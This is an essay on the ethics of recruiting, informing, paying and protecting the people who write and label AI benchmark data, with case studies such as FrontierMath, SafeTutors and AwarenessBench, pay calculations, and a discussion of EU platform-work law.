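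The best evidence suggests that shortening a consent form saves time but does not improve understanding. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* involved more than 4,000 people at 154 sites in 21 countries, and those who received a shorter, simpler form understood the study as well as those who received the standard one. Changing the medium may help more. *Use of Videos Improves Informed Consent Comprehension in Web-Based Surveys* assigned 665 men in the United States to a standard form, a list of common questions or one of two kinds of video, and reported that the videos improved comprehension.

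These were medical and psychological studies, and annotators may behave differently. A crowdworker has more reason to look for the pay and the time limit than for a sentence about publication. *Randomized study of two different consent procedures on recall* cites evidence that readers don't give every part of a form equal attention and were more likely to recall a word placed in the text on risks or procedures. A requester who wants workers to notice an unusual term could therefore put it next to the description of the work, then ask one question about it before the task opens. The requester would also learn from the answers how many people missed the term.

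### Violent and hateful material

*Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) opens with a story assembled from documented cases. A crowdworker accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages that people sent to a suicide crisis line. The messages bring back symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and the worker cannot sleep for days. The task's title accurately described the work but left out the content of the messages.

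The researchers interviewed 23 people who had designed tasks involving sensitive content, 16 in industry and seven in universities. Seventeen had used hate speech and nine had used violent or graphic material. The interviewees had no common standard for when to warn annotators. One assumed that people who use the internet every day are used to such material. Another checked samples with colleagues to agree on how much was tolerable, and a third gave a warning only if the share of negative material seemed high enough.

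The warnings varied as much as the reasons for giving them. One designer put "toxicity" and "minority groups" among the task's search keywords. Another said the task might include sensitive or controversial material, without saying what. A third warned that the task could cause fear and depression. One thought an honest description of the task made a warning unnecessary, which is reasonable if the description mentions the sensitive content.

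Designers sometimes learned that their warnings were inadequate only when workers complained. One received emails from workers who had felt unprepared and wanted a warning next time, and a worker told another designer that the material had given him PTSD. A third designer heard from a worker who was glad of the warning because it let them choose whether to take part. Poor warnings may also harm the data. One designer noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly.

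Some designers let workers withdraw during the task as well as before it. One told workers that leaving early would not count against them, but those who did lost their pay for the task.

For a second study, *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held hour-long design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform representatives. They showed participants mock-ups of warnings and filters. Workers generally wanted specific warnings but disagreed about filters. Three preferred to decide task by task, because a filter might hide work they would have accepted, while another wanted to block particular categories. One task designer expected most workers to filter out sensitive tasks, leaving too few participants. One platform representative said that asking workers about sensitive content when they sign up gives a company "some cover".

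Platforms offer some tools for warning annotators. Prolific lets a designer mark a study as sensitive and add keywords, and Mechanical Turk has a qualification that limits adult content to workers aged 18 or over. Neither study measured how well these work. Both collected the opinions and memories of small groups, and nobody compared the distress of annotators who were warned with that of annotators who were not. Qian, Suh and colleagues also cite research in which warnings made people more anxious before they saw the material, especially those with a history of trauma. The better-supported reason for warning annotators is therefore that it lets them refuse, since it is unknown whether a warning protects those who go ahead.

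A warning must be specific to help annotators decide whether to refuse the work. "Sensitive content" could mean swearing or a video of a killing. The annotator needs to know the category (racist abuse, say), the form (text, images or video), roughly how many items contain it and how severe the worst ones are. A description of the worst item is enough to convey how severe it is. In the design sessions, the researchers used a placeholder where a hateful sentence would have gone.

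On judgement items, refusals can change the labels. Suppose that 60% of a population would find a certain comment offensive. After a warning, half of those people, whose reactions the developer most needs, decline the task, as do 10% of everyone else. Out of every 100 people, that leaves 30 who find the comment offensive and 36 who don't. The recorded share is then $30/66$, or about 45%, so a majority vote labels the comment harmless.

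Leaving out the warning would not restore the reactions of people who decline because of it, since some of them would quit halfway or stop reading carefully. Smaller batches probably help more, since a person who refuses 200 hateful posts may accept ten. Developers can also report how many people declined, so that readers know in which direction the labels are skewed.

### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over what annotators were told involved harmless material and well-qualified people. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of advanced mathematics. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* reports that they received roughly $300 to $1,000 for their contributions. They also signed agreements to keep the problems confidential.

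OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. It owned them, and it could see both the problems and the solutions, apart from a set that Epoch AI was to hold back. Many of the mathematicians did not know this. The story came out in stages:

- On 7 November 2024, Epoch AI posted the first version of its paper, which did not mention OpenAI's funding.
- On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 25.2% on FrontierMath when no earlier model had managed more than 2%. On the same day, Epoch AI updated the paper with a line thanking OpenAI for its support.
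- In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had been kept in the dark. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised there. By 21 January the dispute had reached *Fortune*.
- By 24 January, when bruce, in *bruce's shortform*, linked to it on the Effective Altruism Forum, Epoch AI had published a fuller account.

Besiroglu said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier, and that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for the right to be open, above all with the mathematicians (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Epoch AI's fuller account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, describes a narrower restriction. Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI in public, and had asked for it before the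 November announcement, but the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI admitted that it should have told them more systematically.

The first explanations were also unclear about who could see what. Besiroglu described the problems hidden from OpenAI as an existing set, while Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the team was still developing it. The fuller account made clear that Epoch AI was finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, and that OpenAI would own these problems too.

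The objections were mostly about what OpenAI could do with the problems, although it had promised orally not to train models on them. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* points out that a company can gain from a good test without training on it, for instance by running the test on successive versions of a model to see which changes help. Some contributors worried about the dangers of advanced AI and might not have wanted to speed up a leading developer. A commenter on the post doubted that the advantage was large, since OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself.

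Nobody seems to have asked all the contributors what they would have done. AINews reports that Carina Hong, a Stanford mathematics doctoral student, said six of the mathematicians told her they had not been informed. The most detailed account by a contributor appears in the comments on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*. This mathematician had guessed from the start that a company was paying, probably OpenAI, and drafted an email withdrawing from the project, but never sent it and later judged that staying had been right.

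### Consent when the purpose is hidden

One can argue that the mathematicians gave valid consent. They knew the pay, knew they were writing hard problems to test AI models, and did exactly the work they had agreed to do. Similarly, a freelance illustrator doesn't usually learn who owns the publisher. On this view, the sponsor's identity isn't part of the task, so not knowing it doesn't invalidate the mathematicians' consent to the task.

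The argument works only for contributors who would not have cared. Anyone who would have refused agreed to one arrangement and took part in another. The draft email shows that the sponsor mattered to at least one contributor, who could consider it only because of a lucky guess. Others had no reason to guess. Consent was therefore valid for some mathematicians and not for others, and Epoch AI could not tell which without giving them the information.

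An apology could not undo this, because OpenAI already had the problems. Writing benchmark items differs in this way from many psychology experiments, where researchers can explain the study afterwards and offer to delete the data.

The Belmont Report sets a stricter test, accepting incomplete disclosure in research only if the study could not work otherwise, any undisclosed risks are minimal, and there is a plan to inform people afterwards where appropriate. The mathematicians were probably not research subjects, but the test is still useful. FrontierMath passes on risk, at least as far as harm to the contributors is concerned. It fails on necessity, because a problem in number theory is equally hard whoever pays for it. It also seems to fail on informing people afterwards, since contributors still did not know about the funding after the o3 announcement, according to the forum post that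 The Decoder describes.

Epoch AI has since promised that all contributors will have access to information about industry funding and data access before they take part. It also said it would publish such arrangements and contact the FrontierMath mathematicians individually. The policy would have prevented most of the trouble, although it doesn't explicitly promise that contributors will learn a sponsor's name. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* also asks for a written agreement on whether the sponsor may use the data for training, for tuning or only for evaluation.

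### Reasons for telling less

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to hold information back, usually because disclosure would leak the test, influence the labels or breach a client's confidence.

A benchmark loses its value once its questions and answers circulate, so developers can give annotators a description of the items to help them decide whether to do the work. For example, developers can tell them that the items are 40 graduate-level chemistry questions and show them one that has been dropped from the benchmark. Anyone who needs to see real items before deciding can sign a confidentiality agreement, provided that signing doesn't commit them to the work.

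A better reason to withhold information is that it can influence the labels, especially on judgement items. Graders who know that the developers hope a particular model will win may favour it, and annotators who have just read a warning about racism may see more of it. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by explaining the purpose and hiding only the answers. Kwok and colleagues told their annotators what the study was for but showed the two answers in each pair in random order, so no annotator knew which one had been altered. Researchers can also tell annotators that some items test attention without identifying those items. If they warn that about a third of the posts contain racist insults and that the others do not, annotators have no reason to expect one in every post.

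Sometimes knowing a study's purpose would distort the results, as when researchers want to know whether people rate a text lower if they believe a machine wrote it. Researchers can then tell people that they will learn the full purpose only at the end, and ask whether they accept this. The Common Rule's exemption for brief, harmless experiments similarly covers deception about a study's purpose only if people agree beforehand that they may be unaware of the purpose or misled about it.

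Client confidentiality is the weakest of the three reasons, since it protects the sponsor rather than the test. It may still justify withholding a name, because a company might not want competitors to know which skills it is measuring. The notice can then describe the type of sponsor and the access it will have, and say that the name is confidential. FrontierMath's contributors had already agreed to keep the problems secret, so Epoch AI could have asked OpenAI for permission to tell them its name on the same terms. If a client won't allow even the type of sponsor to be disclosed, the notice can at least say that there is a sponsor the researchers may not describe, so that cautious people can decline.

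### A model notice

The following notice is for an invented task, in which crowdworkers check social media posts against a platform's rule on abuse.

> You will read 40 social media posts and decide whether each breaks a written rule. About a third contain racist or sexual insults. There are no images. The task takes about 50 minutes and pays $15, or a share of that if you stop early. We withhold pay only from people who fail three of the four attention checks. An AI company funds this study and will receive your labels, but not your worker ID. We will use the labels to test AI models and will publish the labels under a random code. We record your age group and the time you spend on each post. You may skip posts or leave at any time. You can message us with questions. Before you start, can you tell us who will receive your labels?

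The closing question would be multiple choice, and a worker who answered incorrectly would see the notice again. If many workers got it wrong, the sentence about the company would need rewriting. The notice says "an AI company" on the assumption that the client wants to stay anonymous. If it doesn't, the client's name should replace those words.

People who write benchmark items need additional information because they hand over their own work. A notice for the FrontierMath mathematicians could have added that an AI company would own each problem and see most of the solutions, and that contributors had to keep the problems and solutions confidential.

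## Voluntary participation, pay and workload

A warning about violent posts helps annotators only if they can afford to turn the work down. Participation is voluntary when people can refuse or stop partway without losing anything they were otherwise entitled to, and when neither the offer nor the person making it distorts their judgement.

### Coercion, undue influence and exploitation

Coercion works through a threat. A professor coerces a doctoral student by saying that the student's reference letter will depend on labelling 500 items by Friday. The student would then be worse off for refusing than if nobody had asked.

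Undue influence works through an offer or a relationship. Suppose a developer offers $3,000 for a weekend of labelling videos of killings. Someone with post-traumatic stress, who would refuse at an ordinary rate, decides that it probably won't be so bad and takes the job. Nobody has threatened them, but the money has led them to misjudge the risk. A relationship can have the same effect without money, as when a student agrees to label items for a favourite lecturer who would not have minded a refusal.

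Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, and it can happen even when that person understands the deal and agrees to it. For example, a worker with no other source of income might label images for $1 an hour. The worker knows what the job involves and is better off with it than without it, but the requester pays so little only because the worker has no alternative.

A researcher can address coercion by withdrawing the threat, undue influence by reducing the risk or having someone else ask people to take part, and exploitation by paying more. However, higher pay can also cause undue influence.

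### Whether pay can undermine a choice

Ethicists have mostly debated high pay in the context of medical trials. In 1981 Ruth Macklin warned that large sums could blind people to risks and tempt them to hide facts that would disqualify them. Ezekiel Emanuel replied in the 2000s that an offer is undue only if it leads people to take serious risks against their own interests. Ethics boards already turn down studies with unreasonable risks, so in his view pay in an approved study cannot be undue. Ruth Grant and Jeremy Sugarman argued in 2004 that incentives are usually harmless but become troubling when the person depends on the researcher, when the risks are high or the work is degrading, or when only a large sum could overcome a strong or principled objection.

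The experimental evidence mostly favours Emanuel. In 2021 Scott Halpern and colleagues reported on two real clinical trials in which they had randomly varied how much they offered patients to join. Offering more money brought in more patients in one trial, and the researchers found no sign in either that it made patients discount the risks.

High pay therefore doesn't seem to threaten anyone's freedom in most annotation work. Paying a chemist $100 an hour to check reaction equations doesn't cloud the chemist's judgment, because the worst outcome is boredom. Emanuel's argument is weaker for violent or hateful material, since it relies on an ethics board having vetted the risks, and boards often don't review the risks to annotators who count as workers. Macklin's worry about people hiding facts also applies to annotation, because good pay gives people a reason to invent a degree or rent an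 account. This harms the labels more than the annotators, and better verification addresses it more directly than lower pay would.

Low pay is harder to judge. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti holds that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. By that standard, the worker on $1 an hour does not take the job voluntarily. Others, such as Alan Wertheimer, held that people can validly consent to a deal that exploits them, so a signed consent form doesn't settle whether the pay is fair. On either view, raising the pay would help the worker, while withdrawing the job would leave them with even fewer options.

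### Students at the authors' own university

*SocialPersona* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can work out people's interests from their social media posts. The researchers recruited all their annotators from students at their own institution, Harbin Institute of Technology in China. The students earned 50 yuan (about $7) an hour, more than students there usually get. Five annotators spent about 350 hours in total checking the profiles of users' interests, or 70 hours each if they shared the work equally.

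The pay gives little cause for concern, but the annotators' relationship with the authors might. A student whose thesis one of the authors supervises has to wonder about the consequences of refusing, unlike a student from another department who answers an advertisement. The annotators could be either kind of student, because Zhang and colleagues describe recruitment, pay and guidelines but don't say who asked the students to take part or whether they could stop.

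Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) go further in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. They paid three undergraduates at a South African university the official university rate to label tweets in their native Setswana. They state that the students took part voluntarily, and the university's ethics committee cleared the work before it began. The clearance makes the claim more credible, but the students' freedom still depended on whether they could leave in May, when exams were close, as easily as they could have refused to join in March.

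Researchers can easily reduce the pressure to participate by having an administrator outside the research group post the advertisement and collect the replies, so that the researchers never learn who declined. Nobody should recruit students whose work they grade.

### High-school students in a human baseline

*AwarenessBench* is meant to measure abilities such as judging one's own knowledge or reading a social situation. To compare models with people, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 153 of its questions to 12 engineers, 12 doctoral students and 12 high-school students with an average age of 17. An ethics board approved the study. The high-school students agreed to take part (assent), and their parents or guardians gave signed permission. American rules for research with children normally require both.

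These safeguards address a minor's limited ability to consent, but they don't settle whether the study needed minors. The high-school students averaged 62.7, the doctoral students 65.8 and the engineers 66.7. With 12 people per group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. A benchmark that only needs an ordinary human baseline could use adults.

All participants were offered a flat $70, which is a stronger incentive for most 17-year-olds than for an engineer. But the tasks contained nothing offensive, so the main thing a student could underestimate was how tiring three to five hours of questions would be.

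### Employees and unpaid contributors

OpenAI's engineers presumably labelled the first 50 tasks for SWE-bench Verified as part of their jobs. "Voluntary" is the wrong word for work that an employer can assign, because employees have agreed to a salary and a range of duties and can refuse only within limits. An employer's consent form therefore adds little. It is more useful to ask whether the work falls within the job and its normal hours.

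If employees take the test themselves, a manager who sees their scores could draw conclusions about the employees. An employer that needs a human baseline from its own staff can have an outside firm run the sessions and return only the average.

Unpaid contributors have the opposite problem, because nobody has power over them or owes them anything. Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* could stop whenever they liked, but their reward was uncertain. The prize pool came to about $38 for each question that the models failed to answer correctly, but most of those questions won nothing, and co-authorship required having a question accepted. A professor who enjoys writing hard problems loses little by trying, but a doctoral student who badly needs publications may work for days for a small chance at a place in a very long author list.

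That is closer to a competition than to exploitation, as long as entrants know the odds. After the first weeks, the organisers could have told them what share of submissions was succeeding. They could also credit people whose questions passed review but missed the final cut.

### What a right to stop is worth

Li and colleagues told participants in the *AwarenessBench* study that they could withdraw at any time without penalty. However, the paper's appendix says that the $70 payment went to participants whose submissions passed the quality checks. On that wording, someone who left after four hours would not have been paid.

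Payment on completion makes stopping more expensive the longer a person has worked. If the fee is $F$ and the whole job takes $T$ hours, a person who has already worked $t$ hours earns

$$\frac{F}{T - t}$$

for each hour they have left. With a $70 fee and a five-hour test, that is $14 an hour at the start, $35 an hour after three hours and $70 for the last hour. Somebody who has had enough after four hours therefore has a strong reason to click through the rest at random. If the researchers paid by the hour instead, every hour would be worth $14, and a tired participant could leave with $56.

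Under the Common Rule, human subjects can stop without losing benefits "to which the subject is otherwise entitled". That wording allows researchers to set terms under which an unfinished task earns nothing. The US Food and Drug Administration is stricter about clinical trials, recommending in its guidance that payment build up as the study proceeds, though it accepts a small bonus for finishing.

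In the same study, Li and colleagues excluded and replaced five people (three high-school students, a doctoral student and an engineer) after quality checks. It is unclear whether these five were paid, because the paper's ethics statement says that each participant received $70, while its appendix limits the payment to those who passed. One check looked for runs of very fast answers, and another compared scores with random guessing. Yet the participants' handbook told them to choose an answer at random whenever they couldn't work one out, so a weak but honest student might look the same as somebody who wasn't trying. The handbook mentions neither the checks nor the payment. It does warn that the website wouldn't save progress automatically, so participants could also lose work if they took a break at the wrong time.

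In a survey reported in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), crowdworkers described multi-session studies they had taken part in. About 70% of these studies paid them after each session, 22% paid only at the end, and 8% combined the two.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes part-payments to participants who failed an attention check but had spent enough time on the task and seemed to have worked in good faith. Stopping early can hurt a crowdworker's approval rate as well as lose them the fee, so a requester who wants people to be free to stop in practice can pay for the finished part and approve the submission.

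### Pay per item and per hour

An hourly rate means little unless readers also know how long the work takes. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) reports both. The benchmark tests whether AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry help students learn or merely give them answers. Six undergraduates judged whether the questions were sound and realistic, at $5 an hour. A short item took about 2.5 minutes and a long conversation about 6, so they earned about 21 cents for the first and 50 cents for the second. Three doctoral students then checked whether each item matched its risk category, at $15 an hour, and 24 Prolific workers did a simpler version at $10 an hour.

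The table compares this with three other projects. Hazra and colleagues report the time per item only for the undergraduates, so the figures for the other two groups are calculated as if they worked at the same speed.

| Annotators | Stated pay | Workload | What it comes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazra and colleagues, undergraduates | $5 an hour | 150 short and 100 long items | 16.25 hours, $81 each |
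| Hazra and colleagues, doctoral students | $15 an hour | The same numbers of items | 16.25 hours, $244 each |
| Hazra and colleagues, Prolific workers | $10 an hour | 100 short and 50 long items | About 9 hours, $92 each |
| Zhang and colleagues, students | 50 yuan an hour | About 70 hours each | 3,500 yuan (about $490) each |
| Li and colleagues, test-takers | $70 flat | 3 to 5 hours | $14 to $23 an hour |
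| *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, writers | $5, plus $1 on completion | About 25 minutes | $12 an hour, or $14.40 with the bonus |

These figures leave out preparation time. Before starting, the SafeTutors undergraduates read the guidelines, took a ten-question test, labelled 30 practice items and joined a group discussion. Hazra and colleagues mention paying the doctoral students for calibration but don't mention paying the undergraduates for it. If the undergraduates spent three unpaid hours preparing, their hourly rate would fall from $5 to about $4.20.

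A published workload also lets readers check other claims. Hazra and colleagues write that the undergraduates verified every item, but the six undergraduates could have covered only 450 of the 3,135 short items and 300 of the 2,820 long ones. There were two per subject, each labelled 150 short and 100 long items, and every item they checked had two labels. Checking everything twice at their speed would have taken about 825 hours and cost about $4,100, compared with the roughly $490 that the six earned.

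### Which minimum wage

Hazra and colleagues say in *SAFETUTORS* that $5 an hour exceeded the local minimum wage everywhere they recruited, but they don't name the places. The guidelines of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reproduced in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), instead ask for at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country. Hazra works in the Netherlands, where the minimum is over €14 an hour, while other authors work in India, Ukraine, Singapore and the United States. $5 falls far short if the Dutch university counts as the collector, but is probably enough if the Indian institute does.

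Paying annotators by the standards of their own country lets a rich institution save money by hiring abroad, which is the usual complaint about exploitation. Paying them by the standards of the institution's country may lead it to hire only at home, and annotators in poorer countries would lose the work. A researcher could avoid both outcomes by paying the same rate for the same job, wherever the annotator lives.

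Many papers compare their pay with the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, which makes almost any rate look generous. That minimum last rose in 2009 and would now have to be roughly $11 to buy as much as it did then. *I understand your perspective* (2026) correctly describes its £12 an hour as well above the US minimum, but £12 is slightly below Britain's minimum for adults, which has been £12.71 since April 2026. The raters for *When Empathy Misses the Goal* earned £9 an hour.

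Choi and colleagues paid $7.50 an hour on Mechanical Turk, 25 cents above the federal minimum wage, but crowdworkers are usually contractors, who can keep less of that than an employee keeps of the minimum wage. An American employee on $7.25 pays 7.65% of it in social security and Medicare taxes and keeps about $6.70. A contractor who earns $400 or more in a year from self-employment pays both halves of those taxes, about 14.1%, and keeps about $6.44 out of $7.50. Contractors need about $7.80 to take home as much as the employee. Spending ten unpaid minutes finding each hour of work would also cut the $7.50 to about $6.43 before tax.

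A better practice is to measure how long the work takes and correct the pay to match. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) aimed to pay $12 an hour on Prolific and topped up the payment when the job took longer than estimated.

### Experiments on pay and instructions

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested pay and instructions together. They randomly divided 307 Prolific workers into six groups, and each worker labelled the same 100 photographs of building entrances as "barrier-free" or "not barrier-free" for wheelchair users. A third got detailed rules (no steps, a threshold of at most 2 cm, ramps with a handrail). Another third got a looser version without the measurement or the handrail. The rest got only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. Half of each third could earn a £3 bonus if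 at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| Looser rules | 76.8% | No significant difference from detailed rules |
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Bonus, all instructions together | 80.1% | 3.14 |
| No bonus, all instructions together | 78.2% | 2.47 |

The detailed rules added almost 11 points of accuracy for 15% more time. The bonus added about two points for 27% more time, and its effect was statistically significant only among workers with detailed rules, whose accuracy reached 86.7%. That makes sense, since extra effort helps little if people don't know what counts as correct. Of the workers with detailed rules, 56% said the instructions had helped a lot, compared with 43% of those with the general standard.

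The experiment's design favours detailed rules, because a researcher used them to write the answer key. Workers who judged that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp without a handrail applied the general standard sensibly but were marked wrong. The result shows that clear rules help annotators match the developer's judgments, which is valuable when the rules are right, but it leaves open whether wheelchair users would agree with the rules.

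The effect of the bonus is also hard to generalize to other projects, because it is unclear what pay the workers expected. Laux and colleagues report paying £4.50 for a study that took under five minutes on average, or about £58 an hour, but the text shown to the bonus group described the pay as £4.50 per hour. Workers who thought they were already very well paid may have had little more effort to give. If some workers instead expected about 35 pence for five minutes, the £3 bonus was more than eight times their expected pay.

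Older experiments also suggest that the type of task determines whether money improves quality. In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid Mechanical Turk workers different rates to put images in order and to solve word puzzles. Better-paid workers did more tasks but were no more accurate. Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that bonuses tied to performance improved proofreading, where workers who try harder find more mistakes. A benchmark developer can therefore expect a bonus to help with tedious checking but to make little difference on questions that an annotator can't answer better by trying harder.

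A bonus also needs a fair test. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), each worker compared pairs of AI replies in nine tasks, two of which were gold questions, and could earn a bonus by getting both right. The replies came from training data, but the payment rule would work the same way for a benchmark. Someone choosing at random would win the bonus 25% of the time, and someone who is right 90% of the time would win it 81% of the time. The bonus would therefore favour careful workers, but almost one in five of them would miss it.

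### Fatigue, order and batches

In the Setswana project, the three students labelled seven batches of 500 tweets between 14 March and 24 May. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth batch and the fifth, which coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. Two of the students also began to give the same label many times in a row, as people do when they stop reading closely.

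The total workload was light. The typical gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds, so each student did somewhere between 9 and 19 hours of labelling in ten weeks. Neither labelling speed nor tweet length predicted disagreement on individual tweets. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the best predictor was how close together in time the three annotators labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. They recommend that annotators finish each batch within a set window.

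This was an observational study, and there is another possible explanation for the 0.98. All three students labeled the same tweet within a minute 901 times, so they must have started together and kept pace, and they may well have been sitting together. If they talked about the tweets, their labels were not independent, and the early batches looked better than they were. Agreement would then have fallen partly because they stopped working side by side. Requiring everybody to label at the same time could raise agreement without making any label more accurate.

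Hidden repeats measure drift more cleanly, because they compare annotators with themselves. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers, including whether they found each one annoying. They saw 80 of the examples twice, without knowing which. One annotator kept the same label on 61 of them (76%) and the other on 67 (84%). Few labels changed into or out of "annoying", and the changes went in no clear direction. However, one annotator called 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch.

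Labeling items in random order limits the damage from this kind of drift. If an annotator grows stricter over time, random order spreads the strictness over all kinds of items, so comparisons between kinds remain fair even if the overall rate shifts. If people label all of one model's answers on Monday and all of another's on Friday, the developer can easily mistake a change in their mood for a difference between the models.

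None of these studies varied batch size on its own. The Setswana results suggest that the timing of the work matters as much as the number of items, so a developer who tells students before they start that there will be 3,500 tweets should also tell them the dates.

### What data workers report

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report by the Alphabet Workers Union and the campaign group TechEquity, presents a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 longer interviews. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year.

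Two-thirds of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% waited more than eight hours. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. For a worker on the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting a week reduce effective hourly pay from $15 to $13.59, and eight hours reduce it to $11.76.

Time pressure affects the labels as well as the workers. Some companies set an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers given estimates said these were often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% regularly got tasks they had not been trained enough to do. The union and TechEquity campaign on these issues, and a sample of 160 people is too small to represent the whole workforce. The figures also cover data work in general, of which benchmarks are only a small part.

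Workers elsewhere describe much lower pay. AFP interviewed labellers in Kenya and Colombia for Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Oskarina Fuentes, who works for five platforms from her home in Medellín, earns between 5 and 25 cents a task. To make $7.25 an hour, she would have to finish a task about every two minutes at 25 cents, or every 25 seconds at 5 cents. The article reports that Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, pays about one cent for tasks that can take hours. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of a Kenyan association of 800 labellers, compares such wages to slavery and says that people sometimes aren't paid at all.

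Scale AI told AFP that it makes its pay bands clear and that its hourly rates at least match the minimum wage wherever it operates. It also said that it always warns workers about sensitive topics and that they can stop a task at any time. It did not say whether a worker who stops partway is paid for the work already done. Both accounts of the pay could be sincere if the company greatly underestimates how long tasks take. Records of hours worked would show which account is more accurate.

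Freelancers on Outlier complained to AlgorithmWatch about unpaid training and meetings. In March 2024 the news site Rest of World reported that Remotasks had closed to workers in Kenya and several other countries at short notice. Workers who can lose their accounts suddenly are less free to turn down unpleasant tasks, even if the consent form says they may.

Experts at the upper end of the market earn much more. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the start-up Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages over $133 each per day, but calculating an hourly rate would require knowing their hours.

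### Labour law and the Platform Work Directive

In the United States, the federal minimum wage covers employees but not freelancers, so an annotator's right to it depends on whether a court accepts that they are a freelancer. Workers have sued Scale AI, alleging, among other things, that it misclassified them as contractors. The company declined to comment to AFP on the cases.

The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive addresses the same question. It covers platforms that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly through a website or app, and that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. This includes work done entirely online, so the directive covers many annotation companies as well as taxi and delivery apps. It applies to work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere, so an Outlier freelancer in Spain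 could benefit but one in Kenya could not.

The directive would help annotators in two main ways:

- National law must presume that a worker is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, and the platform has to prove otherwise. An annotator who wins this argument gains the minimum wage and limits on working time.
- A human being must take any decision to suspend or close an account. The platform must explain the decision in writing, and the worker can ask for a review. Freelancers have these rights too.

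It doesn't cover every annotator. A university that hires its own students is not a platform, though ordinary employment law may protect the students. A marketplace that only advertises freelancers and leaves them to agree terms with customers isn't covered either. Prolific and Mechanical Turk are harder to classify, because requesters set the tasks and the pay while the platform controls who sees the tasks.

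Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass national laws, and some already presumed employment for certain workers. Spain's 2021 law covers only delivery riders. Portugal adopted a broader presumption in 2023 that includes online work, and Belgium has had one for platform workers since January 2023. Until a state passes its own law, an annotator there generally can't sue a private platform under the directive alone.

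## What papers report about their annotators

Readers can check a claim that annotators were qualified, informed and willing only against what the researchers published. Test results, consent forms and payment records are usually unpublished, but published figures can still reveal a lot. The SafeTutors paper, by Hazra and colleagues, reports how many items each of six undergraduates labelled. Readers could work out that the students had not verified every item only because the paper included those counts.

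Researchers may have trained their annotators or taken other steps that their paper doesn't mention. Klie and colleagues graded quality management in papers that introduced text datasets. Of the 591 papers, 314 reported human annotation or checking. The reviewers rated the effort as good or excellent in most cases and as subpar in 30%, but they worked from the publications, so a careful team that wrote little could have been rated subpar. They also found that papers rarely mentioned training, pilot studies or working in rounds with corrections in between, and often did not say clearly who had annotated.

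They also found that teams that measured agreement or error rates often used samples too small to support a conclusion. If a team checks 50 items and finds two wrong, for example, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. This finding depends less on what authors left out of their papers.

### How the 2026 audit worked

The 2026 audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues is the largest count of what papers report about their annotators. They counted annotation tasks instead of papers, because a paper may describe its labellers in detail and its graders hardly at all. They treated people following the same instructions on the same data as doing one task.

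The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of papers from six natural language processing venues for 34 terms, such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", and found 1,995 papers from 2018 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then read each paper in full and filled in a form with 26 categories, mostly by choosing from fixed lists. For many of the numbers, it also had to quote the supporting passage. The result was 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. This cost €8,300, or about €4 for each paper the model read.

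To check the model, the researchers had at least two people independently code 72 tasks from 41 papers and then settle their differences. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha 0.606), while the people's original answers matched one another 79.2% of the time (alpha 0.585). This comparison slightly favors the model, because settled answers contain fewer mistakes. The model matched the people's original answers 74.8% of the time (alpha 0.602), which is still close to human performance.

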